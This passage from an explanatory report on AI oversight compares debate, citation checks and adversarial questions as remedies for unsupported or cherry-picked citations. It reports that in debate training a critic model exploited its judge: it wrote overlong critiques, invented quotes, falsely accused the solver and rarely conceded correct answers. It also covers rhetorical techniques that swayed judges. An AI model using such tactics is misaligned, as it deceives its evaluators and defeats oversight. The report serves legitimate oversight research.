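Debate had mixed results with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant. When the researchers' instructions gave Claude Sonnet 4 a belief about the topic, debate strengthened that belief. Its accuracy rose slightly when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. An AI judge that shares the assumption in a user's question might therefore see evidence for both sides and still agree with the user.

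A debater can also win through presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. They rewrote one side's turns to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing meant to anchor the judge, without changing the evidence in the story. On average, these techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which techniques worked.

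Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the rewriting swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way, so their techniques may be more effective than ordinary rhetoric. They also told the models to use these techniques, so the study doesn't show whether models would learn them through training.

In one study, people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this difference, because the study used only four stories, and in each one the same side always spoke first. The two stories in which the correct side went first may have been easier.

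Participants who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. This fits the earlier experiments, where extracts and verified quotes helped and arguments on their own did not. However, people who notice good evidence may simply be better at reaching the right verdict.

Other work suggests that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. On this account, debate might help WebGPT's labelers, since they hadn't seen the pages WebGPT had read. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that the simple form of debate assumes both sides will really oppose each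 other, which two copies of the same model might not do.

### Training models through debate

The experiments described so far mostly tested whether debate helps judges, without training the debaters. Kenton and colleagues trained their mathematics model both to solve problems and to criticize the solutions. A weaker judge read the solution and the criticism, then decided whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favor, and the critic received the rest.

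With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%. The critic's gain was small, but accuracy held up instead of falling as training continued. That matters for questions like the one about the supplement, where a developer has no answer key to show when to stop training.

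The critic also learned to exploit the judge. When the researchers set no word limit, it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, so they set limits of up to 150 words and penalized critiques that exceeded them. This restored the balance, but it left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

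With a weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotes and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed the critic. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. A tool like WebGPT's Quote command would have blocked the invented quotes, but not the false accusations.

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for convincing the judge they were wrong, and by the end of training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. In a debate about sources, an opponent rewarded this way would have an incentive to attack good evidence too, for example by exaggerating minor flaws in the large trial. The evaluator would then have to tell serious objections from trivial ones, which is harder than checking whether a passage supports a sentence.

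Mathematics problems have definite answers. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect in subjective areas, where Nakano and colleagues expected cherry-picking to get worse.

### Harder questions and better judgments of sources

The WebGPT paper also suggests training on adversarially chosen questions, like the TruthfulQA ones that sometimes led WebGPT to quote unreliable pages.

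Adversarial questions expose a weakness in the model but depend on labelers to correct it. For the supplement, such a question might be "What dose of this herb cures insomnia?" A search would probably bring up sellers' pages. If labelers marked down answers based on those pages, the model could learn to use other sources. If labelers found the pages convincing, the same training would teach the model to quote them more.

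That is why Nakano and colleagues said this approach would require close attention to how labelers judge the trustworthiness of sources. The researchers had already completed about 100 comparisons and given the same ones to every labeler to measure how often the labelers agreed with them. They could do the same for ratings of sources and examine cases where labelers trusted a page that the researchers didn't.

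Better ratings of sources would help with the seller's page but not with the omitted trial, since both small trials might come from respected journals. Adversarial questions could help with omitted evidence if developers chose questions where they already knew the evidence on both sides and told the labelers what a fair answer should include. Preparing these questions would make the process much slower than OpenAI's usual comparisons.

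### How the remedies compare

The table shows what each remedy could do about the three problems in the supplement example. The entries for debate and for showing quotes from both sides extend results on stories and short factual claims to answers based on web pages.

| Remedy | Unsupported citation | Wrong source | Omitted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic support checks | Catch many, but a lenient checker misses some | No effect | No effect |
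| Citation accuracy in the reward | Discourages them as far as the checker is accurate | No effect | No effect |
| Citation reward only for correct answers | Discourages them | Discourages it if it leads to a wrong answer and the right one is known | Discourages it under the same conditions |
| Quotes chosen by both sides | Evaluator can compare quote and claim | Helps if the other side quotes a correction | Helps if the other side finds the missing evidence |
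| Debate | Opponent can point them out | Opponent can challenge the source | Helps if the opponent finds the evidence and the evaluator isn't swayed by rhetoric |
| Adversarially chosen questions | Help if labelers notice the mismatch | Help if labelers recognize bad sources | Help only if labelers know what is missing |
| Closer attention to source ratings | No effect | Helps | No effect |
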